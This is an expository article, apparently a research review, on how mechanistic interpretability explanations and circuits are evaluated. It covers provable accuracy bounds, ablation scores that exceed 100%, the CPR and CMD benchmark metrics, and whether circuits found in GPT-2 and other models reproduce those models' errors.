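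Gross and colleagues focused on lower bounds on accuracy but expected upper bounds to be straightforward, since most of their theorems are two-sided or become so by swapping minimum and maximum. A useful upper bound is harder to get, because the trivial bound of 1 is already within 0.08 percentage points of the Max-of-4 models' true accuracy. Closing that gap would require proving that the average model fails on about 13,000 specific sequences, even with the unexplained parts set to whatever values would help it most.

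Proving an upper bound on accuracy also doesn't require knowing which wrong answer the model gives. For 3 + 9, showing that the output isn't 12 is enough. Proving that the output is 11 requires a bound on the model's agreement with a stated rule, using the rule's answers in place of the labels.

| Theorem about the flawed adder | Best provable value | What the proof must show about the ten errors |
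|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is at least b | 0.90 | Nothing |
| Accuracy is at most b | 0.90 | The answer isn't the true sum |
| Agreement with A (it adds) is at least b | 0.90 | Nothing |
| Agreement with B (it reads a second 9 as 8) is at least b | 1.00 | The answer is exactly one too low |

Getting the errors right gives explanation B an advantage only in proving the last theorem. The general method allows such a theorem, and Gross's description of the method to Filan suggests one, in which the theorem limits how far the model's actual behavior diverges from a claim about that behavior. In the Max-of-4 study, however, the claim was that the model outputs the largest number. Agreement with that claim is accuracy, so the study in effect tested explanation A.

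Some recent guarantees compare an explanation with the model without using labels. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) certifies a limit on how far the output of a sparse autoencoder, or a similar substitute for part of a language model, can be from the original part's output. The limit holds for every input in a region built from paraphrases of a sentence. For an early layer of GPT-2, the typical limit was below 1 for every number in the layer's output, which is about as much as paraphrasing changes the layer's own activity. The limits were much looser for later layers. Retraining one of the substitutes to tighten its limit reduced the limit by about 90%.

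Like an objective based on KL divergence, such a guarantee penalizes a substitute that corrects the model's mistakes. This is important for GPT-2. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases, and a faithful substitute has to reproduce those changes. But the guarantee covers one layer at a time, so it limits the differences in that layer's activity without establishing which wrong answer the whole model will give.

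### Noise that does no harm

The sub-cubic proof gives a lower bound on accuracy that is about 30 percentage points below the true accuracy, while the models' errors account for only 0.08 points. Explaining every error wouldn't raise the bound. Nearly all of the shortfall consists of sequences that the models get right for reasons the proof doesn't capture.

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding structureless noise. An explanation captures the strong patterns in a network but leaves out many small terms with no apparent pattern. These terms may nearly cancel in practice, but a proof based only on their sizes must allow for all of them pushing the result in the most harmful direction. If ten unexplained components of an adding machine can each shift the result by up to 0.1, together they could shift it by 1, which would make every answer wrong. But the actual total might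 never reach 0.5, and then no answer would change.

The Max-of-4 models show how quickly this gets out of hand. Their attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are grids of numbers. In the closely studied model, the score rises by about 7 for each step up in the size of a number. Once the strongest patterns have been taken out of all four matrices, the product of what remains changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, or about a quarter of a step. Multiplying the remainders together would show this directly, but it takes too many operations for the shortest proofs. The alternatives give much larger limits:

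| How the proof limits the remaining noise | Largest possible difference in scores |
|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders and inspect the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then apply a general limit based on the product's overall strength | 10.7 |
| Measure the strength of each remainder separately, then multiply the strengths | 43 |
| Do the same with a cheaper measure of strength | 2,732 |

The last figure is larger than the difference in scores between 0 and 63, so a proof that used it could no longer show that the model attends to larger numbers. A better method lowered the limit to 5.67, and the version of it that needed the least computation gave 97. Switching from a better method to the least computationally demanding one for this noise alone lowered the average certified accuracy from 0.675 to 0.316, even though the models and their mistakes were the same.

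The method therefore penalizes not knowing why errors don't occur. This knowledge is valuable because, as Filan suggested, a model may behave very badly on a hard-to-find set of inputs that random testing would probably miss. A tight proof limits how large that set can be. But knowing why errors don't occur is different from being able to explain a failure that has already happened, and we can infer little about one from a model's score on the other.

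### Proofs about networks that make no mistakes

Later studies make the distinction clearer, because their networks were always right. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement with the same effect. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealized copy of a network. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the copy and how much the real network's outputs could differ from the copy's. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right too.

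All 100 networks had perfect accuracy, but an earlier explanation of such networks gave a bound of 0% for all of them. The explanation that Wu and colleagues proposed gave close to 100% for roughly half and 0% for most of the others. They found that many of the networks where it failed departed from the explanation in one of two ways. For the 55 networks without either departure, the average bound was 91.7%. The proofs had therefore revealed gaps in the explanation even though the networks made no mistakes.

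Wu and colleagues warn that a loose bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, since the proof may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Their procedure also gives no credit for explaining errors. If an idealized copy of a network reproduced one of its mistakes exactly, the right answer would not score highest in the copy, and the program would not count that input toward the accuracy bound. Their copies can't make occasional mistakes anyway, because the symmetry that shortens the proof also ensures that a copy correct on one pair is correct on all of them. Any isolated error in such a network would have to come from its departures from the explanation, which the proof treats as noise.

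Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, proved how closely part of a network follows a formula, again without using labels. Their networks add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. They explained the MLP as estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron, and proved that its relative error was at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on which of four curves they considered. The measured error was only 0.03 to 0.05. They attribute the difference to incomplete understanding. Here too, small inaccuracies cancel in a way the proof could not account for: rectangles that cover too much in one place partly make up for those that cover too little next to it, and they had no computationally efficient way to calculate by how much.

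### Estimates instead of guarantees

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard them as a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but note that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Gross told Filan that he saw no fundamental obstacle, and described projects that fine-tune networks to suppress harmless noise so that proofs become possible. But fine-tuning produces a different network, which may not make the same mistakes as the original.

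The Alignment Research Center, which funded the Max-of-4 study, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term, and treats compact proofs as a step towards alternatives. Gross and colleagues suggest one alternative, replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case. The estimate assumes that small terms don't line up unless there is a known reason for them to.

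Gross and colleagues ran a check that gives an idea of how this would work. They replaced the leftover numbers in the four attention matrices with random ones and multiplied them out. The largest difference in scores averaged about 1.31, which is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than the best of the limits that take less computation, which was 5.67. But the estimate was about four standard deviations too low. The real noise had some structure, as it was stronger for larger numbers. They suspect this is because large maximums tend to be further from the runner-up, so training puts less pressure on the model to remove noise there.

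Underestimating a model's error rate is more serious than proving a loose bound, because the estimate can hide errors that a proof would have to allow for. Someone who checked how the flawed adder stores the digits 0 to 8, and saw no reason to expect anything different for 9, might estimate its accuracy at 100%, but a proof based on the same checks can certify only 90%.

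## What does it mean when an explanation performs better than the model?

An explanation performs better than its model when deleting everything the explanation leaves out improves the model's score. Explanation A did this in the adding example, where it recovered 112% of the loss. Such an explanation has failed to match the model. This may be because it found what the model was really doing and left out parts that interfered, which would be good news, but there are other possible reasons.

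### Addition on a circle

The best-known case comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do modular addition. The networks had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it had to generalize to the rest.

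From its weights and activity, they concluded that the network adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a number a, the angle is 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines for a and b into those for a + b, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
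3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. When c is right, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its highest value.
4. It adds up these cosines over five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Using several frequencies separates the right answer from nearby wrong ones. At frequency 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one still scores 0.71. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

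Later work treats this account as established. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests it again on networks with a modulus of 31, comparing the effect of keeping or removing the strongest frequencies with that of keeping or removing random ones.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the network to fit their explanation more closely and measured the loss after each edit. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

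| Edit | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activity that the algorithm uses | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the output | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Restrict the neurons to the terms the algorithm predicts | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

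Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, and restricting the neurons to the predicted terms cut it by 77%.

These edits made the network more confident in answers it already got right. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so a single error among the 12,769 pairs would have put the average loss above 0.00005, more than 200 times the actual figure. The total probability the network gave to wrong answers fell from about one in 4 million to about one in 14 million when only the key frequencies were kept. On a loss-recovered scale where a uniform guess scores 0% and the original network scores 100%, this 70% reduction in loss would put the score above 100% by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

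### Memorised answers beside a working algorithm

Earlier in its training, the same network quickly learned to answer the training pairs perfectly but still got many of the others wrong. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the change with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything in the output except the key frequencies, so it falls as the rotation algorithm starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer those pairs from memory.

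| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general algorithm therefore forms well before the network's answers to unseen pairs improve. During cleanup, weight decay, a part of the training procedure that favours small weights, removes the memorised answers because the rotation algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar never showed the sudden improvement on unseen pairs.

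Around epoch 9,000, keeping only the key frequencies would have improved the network's answers to unseen pairs. "It adds by rotation" would have been a true description of part of the network, but a poor explanation of the network's behaviour, because it predicts right answers where the network gave wrong ones. Any account of why a particular answer was wrong would have to include the memorised part, even if we called the network competent at addition and attributed its errors to memorisation.

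### Noise, missing parts and side effects

At epoch 9,000, deleting everything but the key frequencies would have removed a cause of the network's errors, but by the end of training the same deletion removed something that barely mattered. So an explanation that scores better than the model may have isolated the algorithm and dropped noise, or it may have left out a real part of the computation that causes errors. The ablation itself may also have shifted the outputs in a way that improves the score.

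If the deleted part is noise, it should be useless on its own, and deleting it should have little effect on the answers. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen parts should do much more damage, since some of them will belong to the algorithm. The finished addition network fits this description fairly well. Removing any of the key frequencies raised its loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

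If an explanation omits part of the computation and not just noise, restoring that part should bring back particular errors, and its activity should depend on something identifiable in the input. In the flawed adder, if a separate component changed the second number from 9 to 8, removing it would correct exactly ten sums, and restoring it would make the same ten wrong again.

Parts that lower a model's score can also be useful. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn made-up labels from a prompt. The prompt might label a dozen sentences "foo" if they are pleasant and "bar" if they are unpleasant, then ask for the label of another. In a model with about 4 billion parameters, some two dozen attention heads push the model away from whichever label appeared last. Disabling them nearly triples the model's average preference for the right label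 over the wrong one, but it also leaves the model biased towards the most recent label. A circuit without these heads would score much higher but give a worse account of how the model chooses. Gao and Gao compared each named group of heads with random groups of the same size from the same layers, which makes it less likely that disabling any two dozen heads would have the same effect.

Ablation can raise a score even when the deleted part has nothing to do with the answer. Many transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before later components use it. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, a 3 that favours the right answer and a 4 that is irrelevant. Its length is 5, so rescaling to length 1 turns the 3 into 0.6. If an ablation sets the 4 to zero, the length is 3 and rescaling turns the 3 into 1, which makes the evidence for the right answer two-thirds larger.

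Researchers can test for side effects like this by repeating the experiment with different replacement values. If an improvement appears only with zero ablation, the zeros probably caused it. Switching the ablation can also reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits.

The addition network had no rescaling step, but some of the edits could have helped it in another way. Restricting the neurons to terms in a + b makes each neuron respond identically to every pair with the same sum, which pools information across inputs that have the same right answer. Similarly, averaging the flawed adder's answers over all pairs with the same sum and rounding the result corrects eight of its ten errors, even though the adder has no component that reads a second 9 correctly. For example, its answers to the seven pairs that add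 up to 12 average 11.86, which rounds to 12.

Pooling can't fully explain the addition network's improvement. Keeping only the ten directions that the algorithm uses halved the loss, even though this method handles each input separately. Most of the activity outside those directions seems to be noise in this network, though pooling may account for some of the difference between that 50% reduction and the larger ones.

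### Subtraction

Subtracting b is the same as adding −b, so modular subtraction might reasonably be expected to work the same way. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, using one-layer transformers and a modulus of 97. They divided each network's output into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and the residue left after subtracting all the frequencies, then measured the loss with different combinations of the three.

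| Parts of the output kept | Loss in addition | Loss in subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residue | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies | 4.58 | 7.74 |
| Residue | 5.39 | 21.8 |

In addition, keeping only the key frequencies halved the loss, much as it had for Nanda and colleagues. All of the improvement came from removing the residue, not the other frequencies, which had almost no effect on the result and on their own did no better than a uniform guess (a loss of 4.57).

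In subtraction, the same edit multiplied the loss by more than five million, to 0.71. At that loss, the probability of the right answer is about 49%, compared with almost 100% for the intact network. Removing the residue caused most of this increase, but removing only the other frequencies also made the loss about 40 times as large. The key frequencies were still essential, since the loss without them was 21.9. Furuta and colleagues conclude that every part of the output contributes to the network's predictions. They did not work out the full algorithm, so the residue's role is still unclear.

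These results also show why testing the residue by itself isn't enough. On its own, it did worse than guessing in both addition and subtraction. Removing it slightly improved performance on addition, but the network couldn't do subtraction properly without it. Someone who tested the residue only by itself might have called it noise in both cases.

### One ratio and two areas

For circuits in language models, the standard score is a ratio that can exceed 1 in the same way that loss recovered can exceed 100%. Mueller and colleagues pair each test input in *MIB* with a counterfactual input, which usually has a different right answer. They resample-ablate everything outside a circuit with activity from the counterfactual input, measure m, the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual's answer, and compute faithfulness as

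f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the empty circuit and 8 for the circuit under test, then f = 12/8 = 1.5. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which uses a version of this formula, describes the result as typically lying between 0 and 1. Nothing in the formula guarantees that, since a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can easily go higher.

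Mueller and colleagues derive two scores from f. They measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and plot f against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), meant for finding helpful components, is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD), meant for explaining everything the model does, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

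The flawed adder shows how the two can disagree. For simplicity, let m be the share of sums that are right, which is 0.90 for the whole machine. Suppose the machine always answers 9 when everything is ablated. That is right for 10 of the 100 pairs, so f = (m − 0.10) / 0.80. Suppose also that each circuit's f is the same at every size smaller than the whole machine.

| Circuit | Correct sums, of 100 | CPR | CMD | Machine's ten errors reproduced |
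|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds perfectly, like explanation A | 100 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Reproduces the machine's errors and makes eight more | 82 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Fails at random, like explanation C (expected) | 90 | 1.00 | 0 | at most 1 |

CPR ranks the circuit that adds perfectly above the one that makes extra errors. CMD reverses the order, because 0.90 is slightly closer to 1 than 1.125 is. CMD's ranking is more sensible if the aim is to explain the machine's mistakes. But, like loss recovered, CMD also gives a perfect score to the circuit that fails at random.

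The distinction affected results from the start. One method that Mueller and colleagues tested learns which connections to keep by trying to preserve the model's behaviour. It was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, which they expected because the method doesn't look only for helpful components.

### How researchers used the scores in 2026

Some studies from 2026 don't rely on CPR alone. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports both CPR and CMD for its circuits, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines both but reports CMD when it compares methods on the benchmark.

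CPR, however, determined who led the benchmark's public ranking. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns to rank a model's components by repeatedly picking a random circuit size and adjusting the ranking so that a circuit of that size favours the right answer as strongly as possible. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the average circuit's preference for the right answer, measured relative to the fully ablated model, is more than five times the whole model's.

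That is a good result for finding components that promote right answers, but the circuits are far from an accurate description of the model. They may leave out components that lower the right answer's logit, or the counterfactual activity may inflate the difference between the logits. We can't tell from a CPR figure which is the cause.

Arora and colleagues point out that values of f far above 1 at some sizes can hide values below 1 at others, and that large circuits dominate the score because sizes from 50% to 100% of the model make up half of the area. A random ranking of components gets a CPR of about 0.25 from that half alone, because f has to reach 1 when the circuit includes everything. They therefore added a measure called compactness, which gives more weight to small circuits and counts how often the right answer's logit is above the counterfactual's. Compactness can't exceed 1, but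 it still increases when a circuit is right where the model is wrong.

A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared that method's published circuits with those from their own method on twelve combinations of model and task. The earlier method had the higher CPR, and most of its lead came from values of f above 1. Its average CMD works out at about 0.92, against 0.24 for theirs. Random circuits in the original benchmark, made from individual connections instead of whole components, had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. The top entry by CPR may therefore do worse than chance on CMD, the measure meant for explaining a model's full behaviour.

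Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer a third summary, which caps f at 1 and gives more weight to small circuits. They show that using it can reverse a ranking. In one model, one set of circuits recovered the behaviour at small sizes, while a second set recovered it only at larger sizes and then overshot. The second set scored higher on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and did very slightly better on CMD. On the capped score, the first set scored higher, 0.76 to 0.59.

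Capping the score at 1 is a sensible way to reward small circuits and removes the incentive to overshoot, but it also hides whether a circuit has overshot. Explanations A, B and C of the flawed adder would all get a perfect score.

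## Do circuits that reproduce correct answers also reproduce wrong ones?

Circuits that reproduce a model's correct answers often don't reproduce its wrong ones. A circuit can match nearly all of the model's correct answers and have a near-perfect faithfulness score, yet still give the right answer on most of the inputs the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues showed this in September 2026 by comparing circuits with their models one answer at a time, as in the first section's example of the flawed adder and its three explanations.

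### How the study compared circuits with models

Each prompt in the study has a fixed list of possible answers. The model's choice is the listed answer with the highest logit, and the circuit's choice is defined the same way. As before, correct agreement is the share of the model's right choices that the circuit reproduces, and error agreement is the share of the model's wrong choices that it reproduces.

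GPT-2 small completed the Mary-and-John sentences by choosing between the two names. A four-layer transformer with no MLPs completed the documentation of Python functions by choosing the next argument from 14 candidates. Three larger models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, answered multiple-choice science questions from the ARC test, and the Llama model also did subtraction. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks on which a model made only a handful of errors, since a percentage calculated from five or seven errors means little.

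Some of the circuits came from manual analysis, including the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2. Others came from automated methods, which choose among edges, the connections between components. ACDC tests edges one at a time and drops those whose removal barely changes the output. EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from how sensitive the output is to small changes. Edge Pruning gradually learns which edges to keep. All three were set to match the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and none used the labels.

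### GPT-2 small's 884 errors

The table shows how well four circuits reproduced GPT-2 small's choices under mean ablation, including its 884 errors in 100,000 sentences. Faithfulness here is the ratio from the previous section, which equals 1 when the circuit and the model have the same average logit difference.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
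| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (average of three) | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors, so all four circuits did worse than chance. Since there are only two names, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error outputs the correct name. The manual circuit therefore output the correct name in about 85% of the cases GPT-2 got wrong.

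An overall agreement rate would hide how few of GPT-2's errors the manual circuit reproduced. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 on about 98,620 of the 99,116 sentences GPT-2 got right and about 134 of the 884 it got wrong. Its overall agreement rate was therefore 98.8%. That rate would have been 99.5% if the circuit had reproduced every error and 98.6% if it had reproduced none.

These figures also imply that the circuit is slightly more accurate than the model, at about 99.4% compared with 99.1%. About 500 of the circuit's roughly 630 errors are on sentences that GPT-2 gets right, so most of the sentences where the circuit fails are not ones where GPT-2 fails.

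Faithfulness is a poor guide to how many of the model's errors a circuit reproduces. The manual and EAP-IG circuits differ by only 0.03 in faithfulness, but the EAP-IG circuit reproduces nearly three times as many errors. It is also much larger. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). The EAP-IG circuit keeps a fifth of them, and the ACDC circuit keeps about 1%.

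Error agreement also depends on the ablation method. With resample ablation, the manual circuit's error agreement rose to 40.6%, but its correct agreement fell to 91.2% and its faithfulness to 0.644. With optimal ablation, which here used the constants that brought the circuit's output closest to the model's, the manual circuit reproduced nearly every correct answer but only 10.0% of the errors. The highest error agreement for any of the four circuits was 51.4%, for EAP-IG with resample ablation.

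### Rare errors and narrow margins

The automated methods may have failed to preserve errors because errors were so rare. The methods searched for circuits using 13,000 sentences, and GPT-2 got only 135 of them wrong, so losing the errors would barely have affected the methods' objective.

The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears on the science questions, where the models make many more errors. Gemma missed 38.4% of the harder ARC questions used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors, and a gap remained at most other sizes. The circuits for this task also scored well on both summary measures from *MIB*, with a CPR of 1.002 and a CMD of 0.055.

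The objective can't explain the low agreement on errors either, since these methods were designed to match the model's outputs, including its mistakes. But the objective is an average, so the weight it gives to errors might still matter. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ACDC search on the Mary-and-John sentences with half of the total weight on errors. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. On the 100,000 test sentences, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. A search on equal numbers of errors and correct answers gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

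A more promising explanation is that errors are easily disrupted. A model's margin is the difference between the logits of its two highest-ranked answers. When the margin is narrow, a small disturbance from ablation can change the answer, and errors may often have narrow margins. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's, excluding errors without a match.

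Matching margins removed the gap on some of the science questions. With 2% of Llama's edges, a circuit for the harder questions reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those with matched margins, which is below the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. The circuit was unreliable whenever the model's choice was close. But for Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained in circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges. The subtraction results are hard to interpret because only 20 of the 56 errors had a match.

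Fragility explains much less of the gap between reproducing correct answers and reproducing errors in GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues found matches for 805 of its 884 errors, and a gap remained for every combination of circuit and ablation they tested. With mean ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the matched errors. If it were merely unreliable on close calls, it should have reproduced both about equally often, so it favours the right name in sentences where GPT-2 narrowly prefers the wrong one. Fragility does explain part of the gap for the larger EAP-IG circuit with resample ablation, where matching reduced it from 46.4 to 21.6 points.

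The Python task was an exception to the general pattern. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors but only 65.6% of its correct answers. This shows that an automatically found circuit can preserve errors as well as it preserves correct answers, though this one missed about a third of each. With optimal ablation, the usual gap returned, and the same circuit reproduced 89.9% of the correct answers and 60.0% of the errors.

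A gap can also be small because the circuit reproduces fewer of the model's correct answers. The manual circuit for the Python task had a gap of 41.3 points under mean ablation and 8.2 under resample ablation, mostly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both agreement rates as well as the gap.

### Adding back the missing heads

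If the manual circuit corrects GPT-2 because it leaves out parts that cause errors, restoring those parts should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched all 144 heads for ones to add, at up to 25 positions in the sentence, such as the first mention of the giver or the final word. Their search rewarded circuits for reproducing errors and penalized them for losing correct answers or growing too large. It selected 63 combinations of head and position, which more than tripled the size of the circuit.

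They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new sentences, which included 225 errors.

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| Manual circuit with a fixed bias towards the giver's name | 98.93% | 20.4% |
| Manual circuit with similar random additions (median) | not given | 29.3% |
| Manual circuit with the 63 selected additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |

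The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original but lost 106 correct answers. The best random extension reproduced only 41.3% of the errors, so the result depended on which heads the search added.

The comparison with a fixed bias matters because making a circuit worse can also reproduce errors. The rule "always answer one too low" reproduces all ten of the flawed adder's errors and none of its 90 correct answers. In the Mary-and-John sentences, the wrong answer is always the giver's name, so raising that name's logit enough on every sentence will reproduce every error. Zhang and colleagues set the bias so that the biased circuit lost as many correct answers as the extended one. The biased circuit reproduced far fewer errors, which means the added heads carry information about which sentences GPT-2 gets wrong.

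Another attempted repair filled in the missing parts with their typical activity on errors. This also raised error agreement, but it failed the test because a fixed bias raised agreement at least as much, with about the same loss of correct answers.

The extension also improved the circuit under resample ablation, which the search hadn't used. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. This is good evidence that the added heads belong in the explanation. On a further 5,200 sentences with mean ablation, however, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points instead of 0.41, more than the 0.5-point limit Zhang and colleagues had set when choosing the extension.

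### Why GPT-2 picks the wrong name

The original manual circuit can predict some kinds of failure. It depends on detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 to struggle when both names were repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives Mary something. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. Mentioning John again instead lowered the rate from 0.7% to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The 884 errors come from sentences without the extra mention, so they need another explanation.

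Zhang and colleagues examined the 137 errors that the extended circuit had recovered and traced two ways in which the added heads change the answer. Both involve the heads that copy a name into the output, which Wang and colleagues called Name Movers. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. A Name Mover can therefore copy the wrong name because its query or the keys have changed.

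GPT-2 wrongly completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". In the manual circuit, one group of heads steers the Name Movers' queries away from that name. The extended circuit adds heads that bring in information about the object (here, "bone"), which changes the steering signal and makes the Name Movers attend more to "Courtney". When Zhang and colleagues copied only this altered signal from the extended circuit into the manual circuit, the manual circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

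They checked the object's role by replacing the object with "snack". They ran the altered sentence, recorded what the added heads would have read from the object's position, and inserted it into a run on the original sentence. The rest of the sentence and the heads' attention to that position stayed the same. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the test but held the steering heads' output at its earlier value, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so nearly two-thirds depended on the steering heads and the others must have used some other route. The experiment doesn't show why a bone misleads GPT-2 more than a snack does.

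The keys change through a separate process. Five heads in the first layer alter the network's representation of the right name before any later head attends to it. With the altered keys, the Name Movers attend less to that name, and heads that lower its logit attend to it more. Copying only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Copying the keys at the giver's name, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 of the errors must appear whether only the steering signal or only the keys are changed.

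The procedure that the manual circuit is supposed to carry out doesn't use the object. The object therefore isn't needed to explain how GPT-2 finds the right name, but it is needed to explain many of the model's errors. This fits Moghadasi and Ghaderi's finding that errors on similar sentences were concentrated where the object was "the keys", though those errors may have a different cause. The analysis covers one circuit and one extension of it. Even with the added heads, the circuit did not reproduce 56 of the 225 errors, and Zhang and colleagues don't suggest that the same mechanisms explain errors on other tasks.

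### Searching for the worst inputs

Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the manual circuit's score varied widely from one Mary-and-John sentence to the next. The circuit recovered the model's logit difference reasonably well on average, but on some sentences it recovered tens of thousands of percent. Percentages that large are only possible when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, meaning the model barely favors one name over the other. The researchers recommended testing circuits on the worst cases as well as the average.

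*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test, in which a circuit and its model should outperform each other about equally often. Two hand-built circuits in small transformers passed. Four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers all failed, including those for the Mary-and-John and Python tasks. But the test compares scores against the labels, so a circuit that did better than the model on half of the inputs and worse on the other half could pass without making the same errors.

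*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) made the most direct search for cases where a circuit's output diverges from the model's. It paired each of 1,000 test inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs for resample ablation, measured the KL divergence between the two outputs for all million pairs, and examined the largest divergences. It tested the circuits for the Mary-and-John and Python tasks, and one for completing a span of years, where the second year has to be later than the first.

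| Task | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Spans of years | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst Mary-and-John cases were ordinary sentences. GPT-2 correctly completed "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer was "them". The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. On the Python task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement input, which had an argument named "file", and the circuit answered "file" even though the function being documented had no such argument. The circuit for the years task did much better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

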